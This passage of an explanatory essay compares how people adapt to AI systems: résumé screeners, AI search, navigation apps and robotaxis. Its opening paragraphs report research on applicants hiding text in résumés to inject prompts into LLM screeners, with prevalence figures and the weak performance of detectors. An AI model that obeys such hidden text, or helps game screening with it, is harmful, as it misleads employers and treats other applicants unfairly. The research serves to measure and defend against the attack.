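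Some applicants also try to influence screening software directly, by hiding text in their résumés that software can read but people can't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, checked 196,682 résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ. In the data that goes back furthest, the share with hidden text was 0.6–0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, about 1.2% in 2024, and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers caught on. hireEZ has since added detectors to its live system.

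Older detectors were designed to find hidden commands to the AI, but more than 90% of the doctored résumés contained only hidden professional content, such as lists of skills. Two of these detectors caught 5% and 7% of a sample of doctored résumés. A third caught 87%, but fewer than one in 100 of its alarms were correct.

### Websites and AI search

AI search engines answer questions by summarizing web pages, which gives readers less reason to visit the pages. An analysis of 68,879 Google searches, cited in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), found that 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited, while 15% of users who saw no summary clicked on an ordinary result. The two groups probably asked different kinds of questions, so the summaries may not have caused the whole gap.

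Some publishers reacted by blocking crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI companies. About 75% of top news publishers blocked them at some point, starting in mid-2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release (Zhao and Berman, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, 2025). Smaller sites have been slower to act. In August and September 2025, 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites fully blocked OpenAI's main crawler, compared with 10.6% of the top million (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, 2025).

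Blocking crawlers seems to have backfired on publishers at first. Zhao and Berman compared publishers that had blocked crawlers with those that hadn't yet or never did, and estimated that blocking cut visits by about 7% within six weeks, with a plausible range from under 1% to 13%. After about 20 weeks, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Some publishers unblocked the crawlers in 2024.

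Other sites instead rewrote their pages so that AI search engines would cite them. *GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector for such rewriting and ran it on 10,095 pages that Google's search engine and its Gemini model had returned for real users' queries. The detector flagged 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024, 12.8% for 2025 and 16.4% for 2026.

Part of that rise could not be real. The detector was still about 11 percentage points more likely to flag an ordinary page if AI had written it. If the share of AI-written pages rose by 40 points over those two years, this bias alone would account for about four of the nine points. Site owners who optimize their pages probably also update them often, so their pages would cluster in the latest year anyway.

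An AI search engine tested in 2022 would have drawn on publishers that had not yet blocked it and on pages that nobody had written for it. Those results are a poor guide to its answers now, although neither Zhao and Berman nor Chu and colleagues measured whether the answers got worse. Search companies have also adapted by adding links to sources, partly because publishers worried about losing visitors. Some news outlets now allow only the crawler of a company they have a licensing deal with.

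### Navigation apps and side streets

Apps such as Google Maps and Waze send drivers along the fastest route, which can run through a residential area. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a Google study, used a simulation of Salt Lake City to estimate that the app's users saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon emissions. The simulation used light pandemic traffic, and Arora and colleagues expected larger emission savings as congestion returned. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024), which simulated several navigation services, found that in heavy traffic the emission savings shrink, disappear or reverse as more drivers use the apps. Both results come from simulations rather than real roads, but the second is a good reason not to assume that savings for a few users will hold for many.

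Neither simulation includes towns that restrict traffic in response. Leonia, New Jersey, is a mile from the George Washington Bridge, and its police chief said navigation apps were sending thousands of cars a day through it (WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018)). Drivers had used the town as a shortcut for decades, so the apps were not the only cause. In January 2018 Leonia banned nonresidents from most of its streets at rush hour, and the apps marked the streets as off-limits. The mayor reported far fewer cars, while shopkeepers complained of losing customers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'*.

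A judge struck down the ban that August because the town lacked state approval, and ordered the town to notify the app companies (Fox 5 New York's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*). An appeals court later found that the state had not investigated properly before rejecting the restrictions (CBS News' *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets*). Leonia took years to adapt and then stalled in court, whereas individual employers on Freelancer.com changed their judgment within a month.

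Google Research has since made its routing software treat roughly 100 congested stretches of road in each of several cities as slower than they were, which moved some trips to similar routes. The trial covered ten American cities, according to Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026). Koumpouras (2026) reports in *Google* that rerouting 2% of drivers reduced congestion for everyone.

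### How robotaxis compare

| | Job applications | AI search | Navigation apps | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can people tell they face an AI?** | Rarely | Usually, since most crawlers give their names | No, a car following an app looks like any other | Yes |
| **What do they gain by adapting?** | A better chance of a job | Visits, citations or control of their work | Quieter streets | A few seconds, or amusement |
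| **Is the system's response predictable?** | Partly | Poorly | Fairly well | Very, when someone is in the way |
| **Are errors reversible?** | Sometimes | Mostly | Mostly | Not if someone is hurt |

People who can't tell when they are dealing with an AI tend to change how they treat everyone. Employers on Freelancer.com gave 36% less weight to tailoring in cover letters, even in those written without the site's AI tool. The town of Leonia couldn't ban drivers using navigation apps without also banning customers of its shops. Crawlers are easier to single out, so publishers can block OpenAI's and still allow Google's search crawler. Robotaxis are also easy to recognize, so drivers can push in front of them while still waiting for human drivers. If robotaxis lost their visible sensors, some of that behavior might spread to ordinary traffic.

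The gains from adapting to an AI system also differ between hiring and driving. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, found that hidden self-promotion reliably improves an applicant's ranking when candidates are similar and few of them do it. Applicants compete for the same job, so the tactic loses value as it spreads. Drivers don't compete in this way, so the tenth person to cut in front of a robotaxi saves as much time as the first. Exploitation on the road may therefore be less self-limiting, although saving a few seconds is a much weaker motive than getting a job.

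Robotaxis are most like navigation apps in their predictability. *POTs* (2018) simulated Leonia's roads and calculated how slow the highway had to get before Waze sent drivers through town. If the town made selected streets take up to 75% longer to drive, the highway could slow to 19 mph before Waze rerouted drivers. Some residents elsewhere filed false accident reports to keep drivers away, according to City Monitor.

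The behavior of AI search is much harder to work out. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most methods of rewriting pages for AI search were useless or harmful. People adapt anyway, based on what they believe about the system. Social media creators do the same, and some make more provocative posts because they think the ranking algorithm favors such posts (*Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026)). Someone who steps in front of a robotaxi finds out within seconds whether it stops, so false beliefs about robotaxis should be easier to correct, though a software update may change how the cars behave.

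Errors by a navigation app can be serious, but correcting the map usually ends them. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed a Scottish main road, the A9, as closed and sent drivers down a single-track road, which trapped people in three villages for a weekend (Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*). A collision with a robotaxi can't be undone, and the danger probably also makes pedestrians more careful than applicants, who risk only a rejection.

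Changes in user behavior can outlast the intervention that caused them. Luo (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that a short-video platform's campaign of sleep reminders, meant to cut late-night viewing, raised late-night use by 14.75%. Users showed strong demand for the videos the campaign promoted, and the recommendation software learned from their response. The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

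### What carries over to robotaxis

Small trials can mislead because they test a system before widespread use changes how people respond to it. A trial of a cover-letter tool with a few hundred people would have shown its effects while employers still trusted tailored letters. Similarly, a small test fleet shows how people treat a robotaxi when they seldom see one.

Stable totals are weak evidence that nothing has changed. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion on Freelancer.com during the months when tailored cover letters lost half their influence. Similarly, a robotaxi fleet's crash rate could stay flat while road users change how they behave around the cars.

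The designers of the older résumé detectors prepared for the wrong trick. Robotaxi developers may make the same mistake when they write track scenarios, because scenarios based on imagined misbehavior can miss what road users actually do.

Other lessons don't apply to robotaxis, because a robotaxi can't discard input that it suspects is false. About one in seven of the résumés that hireEZ's faster detector flagged were flagged wrongly. A recruiter can tolerate these errors, since someone can look at the résumé again. If a robotaxi drove on whenever it judged, with the same accuracy, that a pedestrian was bluffing, about one in seven of those pedestrians would really be crossing, so the company has to let most bluffs succeed.

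Researchers also have less data on individual drivers. Freelancer.com could link each employer's decisions before and after the launch, so Cui and colleagues could tell that experienced employers reacted more strongly. Following drivers over time would mean either recruiting volunteers or tracking license plates across a city.
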